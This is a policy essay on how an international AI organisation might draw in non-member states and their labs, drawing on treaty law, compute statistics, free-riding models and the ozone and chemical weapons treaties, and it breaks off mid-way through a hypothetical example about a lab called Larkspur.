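# Bringing non-member states and their AI labs, including those of the AI superpowers, into an international AI organisation

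## Who stays outside an international AI body, and why

An international AI organisation is a body through which governments would agree on rules for advanced AI and check that members keep them. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions, from scientific panels and joint laboratories to agencies that would enforce limits on AI development. The proposals that involve limits would be weakened if the United States or China declined to join, as either may. Companies in these two AI superpowers build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. If either country stays outside, so do its AI labs (the companies and institutes that develop frontier models), and the organisation's rules would apply mostly to countries that build little frontier AI.

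A government may refuse to join because its companies might lose a lead, or because foreign inspectors might get near military and commercial secrets. It may also prefer a body of its own, as China does with the World AI Cooperation Organization. Even a government that agreed with every rule would have a reason to stay out, because other states' restraint makes it safer whether or not it restrains itself. Economists call this free riding, and they have worked out fairly precisely when it makes a treaty fail.

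### How a state joins, in whole or in part

*International AI Institutions* uses "international organisation" for formal bodies with a founding document, such as the World Trade Organization, for small secretariats that serve one treaty, and for informal groups such as the G7 and G20. A state joins a formal body by accepting its founding treaty. An informal group invites people to meetings and relies on each government to carry out at home what they agree there.

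The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for accepting a treaty, including the founding treaty of an organisation. Typically a state helps to draft the text, signs it, and later ratifies it, often after a vote in its parliament. If a treaty requires ratification, signing alone does not bind the state to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes such a signature as a sign of willingness to continue, which obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. That duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not become a party. A superpower could therefore sign an AI treaty, never ratify it, and remain a non-member.

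A state that joins later does so by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Accession is open only if the treaty provides for it, if the negotiating states agreed to it, or if all the parties agree to it afterwards. Founders who hope that a superpower will later change its mind therefore have good reason to include an accession clause in the treaty. Without one, a single member may be able to block the superpower from joining.

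The default rule on when a treaty takes effect creates a similar problem. Unless the text or the negotiators provide otherwise, a treaty takes effect only once every negotiating state has consented to it. A superpower that took part in the talks and then refused would hold up everyone else. Drafters avoid this by setting a participation threshold, a number or combined weight of members that is enough to start the obligations.

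International organisations allow several kinds of partial participation, and each organisation sets its own terms. An observer attends meetings, receives documents and usually may speak, but does not vote. The Holy See and Palestine have this status at the UN General Assembly. An associate takes part in more of the work than an observer, but often contributes less and has fewer rights than a full member. Puerto Rico is an associate member of the World Health Organization. A state can also join a single agreement without joining the organisation. Switzerland became a party to the statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court, in 1948, but did not join the UN until 2002. Similarly, a government might refuse to join an AI organisation but accept inspections of certain data centres or agree to report serious incidents.

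A state cannot create such a position on its own. Under the United Nations convention, a state can consent to only part of a treaty if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree. A state may also attach a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision for that state, as long as it is compatible with the treaty's purpose. If the treaty founds an organisation, the reservation needs the approval of the organisation's competent organ, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Members therefore have considerable control over what they give a half-member. They need that control because an associate status with most of the benefits and few of the duties gives a hesitant government a reason never to join fully.

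### Why a treaty does not reach a foreign lab

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not a party to it, unless that state consents. The next two articles require the state to accept an obligation expressly and in writing, but presume its assent to a right until it indicates otherwise. Members of an AI organisation can therefore offer an outside state access to safety research without much formality, but they cannot oblige it to pause a training run unless it agrees in writing.

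The one exception is that a treaty rule can bind outsiders if it becomes customary international law. For that to happen, states in general must follow the rule and regard it as law. This usually takes years, and a custom of restraint in AI seems unlikely to form while the two states with most of the labs do not practise it.

The convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, so a treaty of this kind ordinarily puts duties on governments, which must then impose them on companies through national law. If France joined an AI organisation, it would have to comply with the treaty and use French law to make French labs comply. Under Article 27, it could not use its own law as an excuse for breaking the treaty. If the United States stayed outside, it would have no duties under the treaty to impose on American labs.

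Member states can still regulate some of what labs from non-member states do. A treaty normally binds each party across its entire territory, so an American lab that runs a data centre or sells products in a member state has to obey that member's law there.

A lab cannot join an international AI body in its government's place, because states make the decisions. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, followed AI diplomacy at the United Nations and elsewhere until mid-2025. He found that many forums include companies and civil society, but that states still decide on the agenda, the negotiated text and how to carry it out.

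### Where the labs and the chips are

The larger a superpower's share of the AI field, the more its absence matters. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models) at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The memo dates from November 2025, but its figures are based on the research group Epoch AI's data on large chip clusters as of May that year.

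In an October 27, 2026 entry on its *Geopolitics of AI* page, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's domestically made chips. This newer estimate is based on customs records and the earlier one on known clusters, so the drop from 15% to 10% does not show that China's share fell by a third.

China's figure is the uncertain one. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China through 2025 (the unit is one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip). Its median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached a total of about 2.8 million by two separate methods, one counting chips and the other working back from what Chinese models need. That total includes chips abroad that Chinese users access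 remotely, and ChinaTalk is confident of it only to within an order of magnitude. It is about a sixth of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, gives for the whole world, if the two counts are comparable at all.

AI compute is more concentrated by ownership than by location. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, citing an Oxford University report, reports that American operators run 87 large AI computing hubs, Chinese operators 39 and European operators six.

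The companies that own the chips are partly different from those that make the best models. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that the top frontier labs were not using much of the world's AI compute, although Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding theirs faster than the world as a whole. An organisation that wanted to limit training might have to deal with both a lab and the cloud company that rents it the machines.

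According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Tech race*, 63 of the 64 best large language models are American or Chinese. The exception is Mistral's Large 4, a French model released in October 2026 that is roughly a year behind its American competitors. States such as France, Canada and Japan are therefore middle powers in this field, with real economic weight but no leading frontier lab (Abecassis and colleagues call them "bridge powers"). An organisation made up only of middle powers could have dozens of members but cover almost none of the activity it was set up to govern.

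### Four ways to reach a lab whose government stays out

Article 34 protects non-member states from new duties, but members can still bargain with companies, decide what is sold in their markets and what their factories ship, and build something that outsiders want to join.

The simplest course is for the organisation or its members to make an agreement directly with the lab. OpenAI and Anthropic made such an agreement with the Paris Call of November 2026, which the US government did not sign. This kind of agreement needs no ratification and can be ready in weeks. But a lab can promise only what its home government's law allows. Labs also face the same free-rider problem as states. If a promise slows a lab down while its competitors have promised nothing, the lab has a strong reason to interpret the promise narrowly or drop it.

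A market-access condition has more force. Members let a foreign product in only if its maker, or its maker's home state, meets a standard. The condition doesn't impose a treaty on the lab, which can always decline to sell. *International AI Institutions* classes such rules as extraterritorial regulation and mentions the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of EU rules to spill over into other jurisdictions, often because a company finds it easier to run one version of a product than two. The effect grows with the size of the market. But a condition on sales doesn't cover systems that a lab keeps for its own use, which may include some of the most worrying ones.

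Members can also restrict the lab's supplies, and here the middle powers have more leverage than their own AI models would suggest. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The European Council on Foreign Relations calculates that the G7 and EU economies, together with South Korea and Taiwan, supplied 81% of China's imports of chip-making equipment in 2024. Japan alone accounted for 30% and the Netherlands for 21%, so those two could do a lot of damage to China's chip production even without Washington. This leverage is shrinking, since the group's share was 89% a decade earlier and each restriction gives Beijing another reason to make the machines at home. But China is still far behind, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

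The same lever is much more awkward to use against the United States. American firms bought almost four-fifths of the world's AI chips in the first half of 2026, so suppliers who cut them off would lose most of their business.

The remaining option is to offer those who accept the rules a share in a joint project, in the form of ownership, access to the results or a vote. Abecassis and colleagues propose a project in which middle powers would pool chips, data and researchers to build frontier models. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They also project that the hardware for a single leading cluster will cost about $20.6 billion by 2028. A share in such a project is plainly worth something to a country that could not afford one alone. Its value to a lab already at the frontier is much less clear,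 and probably depends on whether the project gets there too.

Closed markets and withheld chips penalise states that stay out, and a share rewards those that join. Environmental economists began studying decades ago whether such penalties and rewards are large enough to change a government's mind.

### Free riding and the small coalition

Pollution treaties have the structure that matters here. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost of the cut, and the benefit spreads over the entire world. The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, puts a number on the result. In his simplest model, countries differ only in size, and a country that acts alone sets its carbon price at

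carbon price = (its share of world output) × (global damage from one more tonne)

If the world had ten equal countries, each would act as though a tonne of emissions did a tenth of its real harm, and together they would make 10% of the effort that would be best for them all. With countries' actual sizes, the figure is about 12%.

Treaties are supposed to fix this. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, cites a 1991 count of more than 140 environmental treaties, excluding bilateral ones. But no world government exists to make states join or stay. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Scott Barrett (1994) used two models to study what a treaty can achieve if only its members' self-interest holds it together. In one, the treaty's terms, the number of signatories and the behaviour of outsiders are determined together, and in the other, countries face the same choice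 repeatedly. Such treaties achieve little in both models when many countries share the resource.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, made this more exact with a linear model, in which each country that cooperates adds the same fixed benefit for all. Only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but "small" can mean fewer than three or as many as 200, depending on the problem. Cooperation among 200 or so holds only when the gains from it are small. Barrett also concluded that deterring free riders is a bigger constraint than making members keep their word. For an AI organisation, that would mean that even perfect inspections of members would not address the main problem.

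In Nordhaus's starker version of the result, if identical countries form coalitions freely and nobody penalises outsiders, the only stable coalitions have two or three members. Ten countries would split into five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient one. Larger coalitions break up because each new member raises the effort the treaty requires of everyone, so a country saves more by leaving while the others continue.

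When countries differ in size, the model pairs the largest with the second largest, and Nordhaus suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China might be an example. If the same held for AI, the two superpowers would be more likely to partner with each other than to join a broad organisation. This is only an analogy, since the model leaves out military rivalry.

His remedy is a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the goods' carbon content. The tariff works as an external penalty, meaning that it takes away something outsiders value in a different area, trade, and so changes the payoffs of their climate decision. If members could retaliate only through climate policy, their only threat would be to pollute more, which would hurt them too.

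Nordhaus tested this on a model of the world with 15 regions, trying four target carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from zero to 10%. With no tariff, no region joined at any price. At targets of $12.50 and $25 a tonne, a 3% tariff captured all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100 the club never reached full participation, even with a 10% tariff. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions found it cheaper to accept the penalty than to join, and a club with few members has too little trade to penalise outsiders much. Designers of an AI treaty might see this as a reason not to ask for too much at once.

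His figures for the United States show how this works. Suppose the target is $25 and all the other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, joining leaves the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4% tariff, staying out costs it $15.6 billion in trade, while joining brings in $36.7 billion because it can then levy the tariff on others. After subtracting the original $8.2 billion loss, joining leaves it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

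Tariff pressure worked better on some economies than on others. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff above zero, Canada joined in 88%, the EU in 83%, the United States in 70%, China in 63% and India in 53%.

Nordhaus rules out side payments because no division of the gains is stable if members may divide them in any way they like. Suppose three countries can gain 300 by cooperating and any two can form a majority. They might agree on 100 each, but two of them could then take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third could respond by making one of them a better offer. This instability bears on any plan to win members with shares.

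### A worked example with ten states

As a small example of how these forces combine, suppose ten equal states can each choose whether to restrain their AI labs. A state that does so gives up 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. If *k* states restrain their labs, each of them ends up with *k* − 3.5, and each of the others with *k*.

No state will do this alone, since it would give up 3.5 and gain only 1, a net loss of 2.5. If all ten did it, each would have a net gain of 6.5.

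Suppose some of these states form a coalition whose members restrain themselves only if doing so leaves them jointly better off. With three members, each would end up with −0.5, so they don't act. With four, each gets 0.5, so they do. If one of the four left, the other three would stop restraining themselves and the leaver would drop from 0.5 to zero, so all four stay. A fifth state would get 1.5 by joining but gets 4 by staying out, so the coalition stops at four. The ten states together get 26, compared with 65 under full cooperation, and each outsider gets eight times as much as each member.

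The same arithmetic explains Barrett's odd finding that large coalitions form when their members have little to gain. If the cost of restraint rises from 3.5 to 9.5, all ten states join, because restraint would no longer benefit a group of nine and any departure would end the coalition. Each state then gains only 0.5.

In the next case, each member penalises outsiders, for example by closing its market, and so imposes a loss of 0.6 on each of them. An outsider deciding whether to join should compare its payoff in this table's row for the current number of members with a member's payoff in the row for one more member.

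| Members | Each member has | Each outsider loses to penalties | Each outsider has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | – |

An outsider facing four members gets 1.6 and would get 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. With five members, it gets 2.0 outside and would get 2.5 by joining, so it joins, because the penalty for staying out now exceeds the 2.5 net cost of joining. Once there are six members, none wants to leave and every outsider wants to join, so membership grows to all ten.

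A coalition of four would struggle to grow to six, because no single state will join first. Two would join together, since each would move from 1.6 to 2.5. A coalition of four would therefore fail the stability test Nordhaus uses, which allows for groups changing sides together. In a real treaty, a participation threshold lets states join together in this way. If the obligations and penalties start only when six states have ratified, no state has to join fifth and hope that a sixth will follow. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has both a threshold and trade restrictions against outsiders.

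Now suppose one of the ten states is a superpower. Restraint would make it give up a lead that the other nine don't have, so let its net loss from joining be 10. The nine members can inflict a loss of at most 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, so it stays out. To bring it in by penalties alone, each member would have to inflict a loss of more than 1.1, nearly double the current 0.6. Otherwise the remaining 4.6 has to come from benefits of joining, such as a share in a joint project. If there are two superpowers and both refuse, the other eight still stay in, because any that left would lose 4.2 to save 2.5. However, the example gives every state's restraint the same value. Nearly all the leading models are in two countries, so those eight would have rather little to restrain.

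The model also leaves out what the penalties cost the members who impose them. Nordhaus's penalties cost them nothing, because a small tariff makes the country that imposes it slightly richer. He contrasts this with European sanctions on Russian energy, which raise energy prices in Europe. A middle power that shut out the best American AI models would probably be closer to Europe's position, because its companies would have to use worse ones.

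Retaliation is also missing. Nordhaus assumes there is none and proposes changing trade law to forbid it, which requires the cooperation of the states that might retaliate. In the ten-state example, with nine members in and one superpower out, each member is 2.3 better off than it would be if it left. A member leaves if the superpower's countermeasures and the member's own losses from imposing penalties add up to more than 2.3, and leaving would end both. The margin for each of the remaining eight then falls to 1.7.

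## How the ozone and chemical weapons treaties drew in outsiders

Two treaties have used trade penalties of this kind against states that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The outsiders that mattered most to it were China and India. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in 1993, bans chemical weapons and puts part of the civilian chemical industry under inspection. The United States ratified it only days before it took effect.

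### The ozone treaty's trade rules

If only some countries limit CFCs, factories can move to the others and ship the chemicals back, which economists call leakage. The Montreal Protocol guarded against this by limiting each country's consumption (production plus imports minus exports) as well as its production, and by restricting trade with non-parties under Article 4.

The original wording, in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, covered three kinds of goods. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect on 1 January 1989. Within three years they were to list products that contained the chemicals, and any member that did not object to the list then had a year to stop importing those too. Within five years they were to decide whether they could also ban imports of goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such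 as microchips, which manufacturers cleaned with CFCs. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that experts found this last ban impracticable and that members never adopted it.

The original text banned only developing-country members from exporting the chemicals to outsiders, starting in 1993. The amended version of UNEP's *Article 4* applies the ban to every member from the same date and covers more groups of chemicals. Under both versions, members must discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and may not give new subsidies, credits or insurance for exporting plants that would produce them. Technology for recycling the chemicals or developing substitutes is exempt, so an outsider could still buy what it needed to comply.

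Under the amended article, a state that has joined the protocol but has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical also counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. So whenever members added a chemical to the list, a state that kept to the old list risked losing part of its market.

Paragraph 8 of the article exempted a non-party from the bans if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the limits and the trade rules, and if it had submitted data to show this. UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* gave Colombia this exemption from 1 January 1993, the day the export ban began. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* let other non-parties claim it provisionally if they declared their compliance and sent their data by 31 March 1993. UNEP's *Status of ratification/accession/acceptance/approval of the agreements* (2004) shows that Colombia joined the treaty that December, and that Dominica, Grenada,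 Jamaica, Lebanon and Peru all joined on the day of the March deadline. That looks like a response to the trade rules, although dates alone can't prove it.

### The fund, and why China and India joined

The Montreal Protocol had 46 signatories, including the United States, the Soviet Union and the European Community, but China and India refused to sign. According to Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, this worried the members because the two countries had 35% of the world's people and fast-growing demand for ozone-depleting chemicals, though they used only a small fraction of the world total in the late 1980s. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four.

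Developing countries objected to the 1987 Montreal Protocol over who should pay. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but consumed 88% of its CFCs. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its targets and a general promise of subsidies, which many of them did not believe. In 1989 China proposed a fund that industrialised countries would finance in full, and asked those countries to provide the more expensive CFC substitutes free of charge.

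Members agreed to create such a fund, the Multilateral Fund, in London in 1990. It pays developing countries' costs of complying. Rich countries finance it in proportion to their UN dues, and according to Barrett they had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007. The London Amendment also required developed countries to transfer the best available substitutes and the technology behind them.

China acceded on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, and each accepted the London Amendment on the same day. (Pfluger has them signing a day apart in June 1990, but UNEP's list gives the dates above.)

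China had several reasons for joining once the money was available. Its refrigerator makers exported a good deal and wanted to keep selling to member countries. Pfluger considers the fund the key factor for firms that sold only at home, such as foam makers. China's environment agency was short of resources and stood to gain staff training and authority by running the fund's projects. Chinese scientists had also been pressing the government on ozone since at least 1986.

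India had almost none of this domestic support. Two-thirds of its users were small or informal businesses that the government did not know how to find. Officials feared that India would depend on foreign companies for substitutes it could not make, and critics accused rich countries of "green imperialism", or forcing their environmental views on poor ones. India joined anyway, because it saw no better way to get the money and technology and avoid the trade bans.

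### Whether the threat or the money did the work

Scott Barrett, whose models predict that self-enforcing treaties will usually achieve little, regards the trade restriction as the main reason Montreal did better. He argues that threats to cut off trade often lack credibility because carrying them out hurts the country that makes them. Under Montreal, however, shutting out an outsider's CFCs also prevented leakage, so members had their own reason to do it. He gives the fund a supporting role, as a positive incentive for developing countries.

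The trade restrictions were probably in force, but most outsiders seem to have joined before they had lost much. Barrett says members never had to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough. But Article 4 applied the import ban automatically from 1990, and Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India's potential market shrank because it could not make deals with members.

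Pfluger instead ranks the payments as the dominant factor and the sanctions second, at least for China and India. UNEP's list shows eight states joining in 1991, 21 in 1992 and 31 in 1993, excluding successor states of Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia. This increase is consistent with either explanation, because the export ban for all members began in January 1993, only five months after the London Amendment took effect.

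Economists have also tried to estimate how countries' decisions affected one another. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, treats ratification as a game in which each government decides each period whether to take part. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, cites this work for the view that the trade measures helped bring about near-universal membership.

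China asked for a fund, got one and joined within a year, which suggests that the money mattered more to it than the trade bans. For India, the effects of the fund and the bans can't be separated. Neither measure would probably have been enough alone. The bans had not persuaded China or India to join by 1990, when there was no fund, and without the bans exporters could have kept selling the old chemicals to members.

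### The producers and their substitutes

The treaty also suited the companies it regulated. Barrett notes that the makers of ozone-destroying chemicals were the best placed to develop replacements, and that the treaty gave them new markets in place of those it closed. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026) adds that some major American firms were already patenting the next generation of chemicals and saw an advantage in a treaty that would speed up their use worldwide.

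Dugoua's evidence suggests that the substitutes for CFCs were not ready before the talks, and that the treaty did more than ratify what industry was about to do. She counted how often 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs appeared in American patents and in scientific articles. Few patents or articles mentioned them before 1987, and the trend was flat. Relative to industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% after the protocol and articles by about 500%. A second method, which builds a closer match from a weighted mix of the comparison chemicals, gave smaller increases of 135% and 180%.

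Dugoua found that patents rose gradually after governments signed the treaty. If companies had been hiding finished research until a treaty made it valuable, patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed.

The companies' history supports the same conclusion. DuPont, the American chemical company, took CFCs out of its own spray products in the 1970s to protect its public image. Pump sprays were a cheap alternative, but CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. Manufacturers began looking for substitutes in the late 1970s and gave up around 1981, because the new chemicals would have cost two to five times as much and they saw no regulation coming. They knew which molecules to try, some of them since the 1930s, but not how to make them cheaply, whether they were toxic or how to adapt existing equipment.

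Producers' interest in the treaty grew partly because of the treaty itself. The 1987 text required a 50% cut by 1998, which industry thought it could manage. Once firms had invested in substitutes, governments found it easier in 1990 and 1992 to agree to a complete ban. Dugoua concludes that a modest but binding first agreement can lower the cost of the next one.

### The chemical weapons treaty and the American chemical industry

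The Chemical Weapons Convention applied the same kind of pressure to a superpower. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules, and its restrictions on trade with non-parties take effect in stages. Some require an end-use certificate, a written assurance from the importing government that nobody will turn the chemical into a weapon. The facility counts in the last column are those Joe Biden, then a senator, gave at a hearing in April 1997.

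| Schedule | What it lists | Trade with non-parties | US facilities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons and their direct precursors, with little or no commercial use | Banned from 29 April 1997, when the treaty took effect | 11 |
| 2 | Direct precursors with limited commercial use | Exports need an end-use certificate for three years, then a complete ban | Fewer than 35 |
| 3 | Indirect precursors with wide commercial use | Exports need an end-use certificate; members consider further measures after five years | About 100 |

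The United States had helped to write these penalties, which were meant for rogue states. The Reagan administration proposed the treaty in 1984, President Bush signed it in 1993, and Biden told the hearing that the country had insisted on the penalties under both presidents. By early 1997 the Senate had still not approved ratification, and the treaty would take effect on 29 April whether or not the United States joined.

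The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members had more than 90% of American capacity for making basic chemicals, campaigned for approval. It estimated that the restrictions could put $600 million a year in sales at risk, according to a White House fact sheet hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) as *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*.

Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, challenged that number at a hearing on 15 April, recorded in the committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). He pointed out that the association had first claimed $600 million in lost exports and had since cut this to $227 million. The association's president, Fred Webber, conceded the error. He said the $600 million had been an estimate of exports, but the correct figure was $500 million to $600 million of combined exports and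 imports.

Two days later RPC's *Important Questions Remain* (1997), a paper by the Senate Republicans' policy committee, gave the association's upper bounds as $227 million in exports (about 0.38% of all American chemical exports) and $426 million in imports. The total is slightly above Webber's range. The paper also reported the opponents' argument that American firms could make the missing goods themselves and might even gain from doing so.

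Even $227 million may be too high. Helms said more than half of the revised figure came from one pesticide, amiton, which went largely to countries that had not ratified. If so, those sales were safe as long as the United States also stayed out of the treaty, since non-parties can keep trading with each other. Webber promised the committee an analysis, but the printed record does not contain one.

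The industry stood to lose less than half a percent of its exports, but it had other reasons to lobby. Webber called the estimate "the tip of the iceberg" and said that all the industry's major trading partners had signed the treaty. The treaty also required little of most firms. About 2,000 plant sites would have to file declarations, most on a very simple form, and only about 200 would face both reporting and inspection.

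The companies had also spent years shaping the inspections. In 1989 Will Carpenter of the chemical company Monsanto, who spoke for the association on the treaty, warned that a good treaty would mean significant losses of confidential information. By 1997 inspected plants could help negotiate agreements on what inspectors would see, and the industry had tested the procedures in its own factories. Webber said Carpenter had become a strong advocate of ratification.

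Not everyone supported the treaty. Smaller firms told the committee they feared espionage and paperwork, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the big companies wanted to sell dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber, who had brought a letter of support from executives at DuPont, Dow, Monsanto and other companies, called such charges shameful.

The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records that the Senate approved ratification by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April. The treaty took effect five days later. It is impossible to tell how many votes the trade restrictions changed. Chuck Hagel, a Republican on the committee, said that he would decide on national security grounds and that commerce mattered much less. The lobbying probably helped most by weakening the claim that the treaty would ruin American business. The restrictions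 gave the industry a date and a dollar figure to cite against that claim.

### How well AI chips and AI services fit

Trade rules like the Montreal Protocol's suit AI chips fairly well, because chips are physical goods that customs officers can inspect and TSMC makes almost all the leading ones. Chip smuggling into China is already a serious weakness, but the protocol succeeded despite a black market in CFCs.

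Trade bans like Montreal's fit AI services much less well, because a model can answer a customer in another country without any goods crossing the border. Montreal's three kinds of goods have rough equivalents in AI. Access to a foreign model corresponds to the chemical, and an app containing that model corresponds to the refrigerator. A member state could probably police both through the companies that sell them. Code or a drug design produced with the model corresponds to the microchip cleaned with CFCs, but it may show no sign of which model was used. Montreal's members gave up on banning products made with CFCs even though those products were physical, and an AI organisation would have even less to inspect.

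Whether substitutes exist depends on what the AI treaty demands. If it requires labs to test their models, secure them and report incidents, a model that meets the standard is the substitute, and the lab can sell it to the same customers. A chip with built-in features for checking how it is used could replace one without them. If the treaty requires labs to stop training more capable models, they have nothing comparable to sell.

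Dugoua's results are some evidence that substitutes need not be ready at the start. A modest binding rule might encourage AI companies to invest in better ways of testing and monitoring models, and so make a stricter rule cheaper to comply with later. However, the chemical companies already had a short list of molecules to work on, while researchers have no such list of methods that would make a highly capable AI system safe.

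The Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members was believable partly because carrying it out served members' own interests. This applies only partly to an AI organisation. A state that restrained its own labs would have good reason to keep out unrestrained competitors. But middle powers have no leading lab to protect, so closing their markets would mostly hurt them.

Paying reluctant states would cost far more than it did under the Montreal Protocol. All contributions to the Multilateral Fund up to 2007 would cover about a ninth of the projected hardware cost of one leading AI cluster in 2028. A fund could still help poorer countries to join and comply, but it could hardly compensate a superpower for giving up a lead in AI.

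The biggest difference between these treaties and an AI agreement is that the leading state, the United States, supported the treaties. It was the second country to ratify the Montreal Protocol, after Mexico, although Ronald Reagan had to overrule his own administration to approve the deal. When trade restrictions pushed the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, three presidents had already backed it and chemical companies had helped to write its rules. Neither the United States nor China is asking for a binding international limit on frontier AI. Limits on training would also affect an AI lab's main business, so the threat of losing 0.38% of its foreign sales would be unlikely to make it lobby for joining.

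The Montreal Protocol's exemption for compliant outsiders may be worth copying if a superpower objects mainly to membership. It would let American or Chinese companies keep their access to members' markets and suppliers while their government stayed out. But to qualify, Colombia had to submit its data and let other governments judge its compliance, and a superpower might object to that as much as to joining.

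## Certifying countries and closing markets to the uncertified

Colombia kept its trade under the Montreal Protocol because other governments examined its ozone policy and judged it good enough. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a whole AI regime based on such judgements. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards, audit how well each country regulates its AI labs, and certify the countries that pass. Certified countries would then refuse to import AI products from the rest.

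### From standards to a closed market

A group of like-minded states could start the IAIO without a treaty, because it would need no legal power over anyone. Members would enforce its standards through their own trade laws. Trager and colleagues leave open whether it should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership with companies. They limit it to civilian AI because they expect arms control to take much longer, so it would not cover systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

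Members would agree on standards for frontier AI and write them into national law. In the version Trager and colleagues sketch, a company needs a licence to operate, and another to train any model that uses more than about 10²⁴ computing operations. It must submit its training plans beforehand. Data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips also need a licence, and may not rent those chips to unlicensed companies. The 10²⁴ figure is only an example, and regulators would adjust it as algorithms improved. It is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals.

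The IAIO would then audit the country to check that its law contains the standards and that its regulator can enforce them. The national regulator, not the IAIO, would inspect the labs, because an international body that examined the leading labs would learn their algorithms and training methods and might leak them. A country too small to have a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies instead.

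Members would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries or depend on it anywhere in their supply chain. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI inputs to those countries. In the strongest version, imposing these bans is a condition of certification, so a member that kept buying from an uncertified country would lose its certificate. This rule would discourage states from leaving the punishment of outsiders to others, as they usually do, because they would have to act together to avoid punishing an outsider. Trager and colleagues accept that this version would be harder to launch. They add that if a key market left, others might follow until the bans became optional again or the regime collapsed.

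The scheme should appeal to a superpower because no foreigner inspects its labs, but this also makes its certificate less believable. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), once compared the agency's inspections to those of a lift company, and said that a sign saying the owner of the house had checked the lift might not be as credible. Trager and colleagues quote him in support of IAIO monitoring for states that ask for it. His point seems to apply even more to the United States and China, whose regulators would be inspecting companies that their governments depend on.

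Secrecy also makes the standards harder to set. If an American lab found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the computing threshold for requiring a licence should fall, but the US government would not want to explain why. The IAEA uses non-disclosure agreements and private briefings for its director to handle secret intelligence from governments. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could do the same, or could consider a standard that a state recommends without giving its technical reasons. They expect such measures to reduce the problem but not solve it.

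### What the ban would do to one lab

Suppose a lab called Larkspur is based in a superpower that has refused to be certified. Larkspur makes $10 billion a year in profit, $4 billion of it from customers in member states. The ban takes away that $4 billion. Larkspur also loses $1 billion in profit from companies at home that build its model into products for export, because the ban covers those products too and the companies switch to a certified model.

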